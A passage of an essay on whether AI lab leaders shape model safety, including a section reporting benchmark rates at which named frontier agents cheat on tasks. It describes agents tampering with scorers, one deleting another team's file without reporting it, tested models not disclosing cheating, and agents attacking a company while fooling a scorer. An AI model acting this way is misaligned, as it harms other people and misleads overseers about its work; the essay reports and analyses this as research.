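Stubborn individuals started much of the work on AI safety. In 2011, when Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, a representative committee of AI researchers would almost certainly have rejected the subject. Karnofsky directed a large amount of money to the field when hardly any other foundation would fund it. Groups that must agree tend to drop ideas that sound silly, including some that are right.

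A dominant leader can also keep a large company focused on the same goals. In *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, Olson (2026) partly credits a "mission-obsessed culture", with Amodei as its "high priest", for launching more than 30 products and features in one month. This speed is a mixed advantage because each launch also has to be checked. But the same unity helps when the leader wants caution. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait without waiting for its rivals, and xAI corrected one of Grok's faults in about a day.

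The argument from unpopular fears applies better to choosing research than to releasing models, as Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic suggested. It also benefits from hindsight, because people remember the founders whose odd convictions turned out well, but Yudkowsky's first odd conviction was that he should build a superintelligence as fast as possible. A lab also doesn't have to choose between speed and checks for every decision, since one named person can be responsible for acting quickly while several others can stop the action.

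### How often the models cheat

If leaders' views strongly affected how safe a lab's models are, models from one lab should resemble one another more than they resemble a rival's. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows a rough test of this because it includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, the measure uses 25 scenarios, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

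| Company | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

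The cheating rates of two Google models differ by 55 percentage points, which is more than the gap between OpenAI's best model and xAI's. The change of management at Google DeepMind in August can't explain all of the variation among Google's models, because Gray Swan's November reports on Neon and Hydrogen are dated only six days apart, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. The details of how a lab trains each model seem to matter a great deal, and a founder's opinion about extinction is only distantly connected to them.

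Which company made a model matters somewhat, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models with the lowest rates. But some of the differences in rates are small compared with the uncertainty. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also changes with the test, and Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in a document or web page. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself.

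Models from labs with very different leaders also cheat. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked, most did not disclose it. The most likely common cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a high score even when it cheated to get it.

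Four months after OpenAI's agents attacked another company while trying to fool a scorer, its models had the lowest cheating rates. There are no comparable figures from before July, so nobody can tell whether the accident brought the rates down, but it gave OpenAI a stronger reason to reduce cheating than any of its rivals had.
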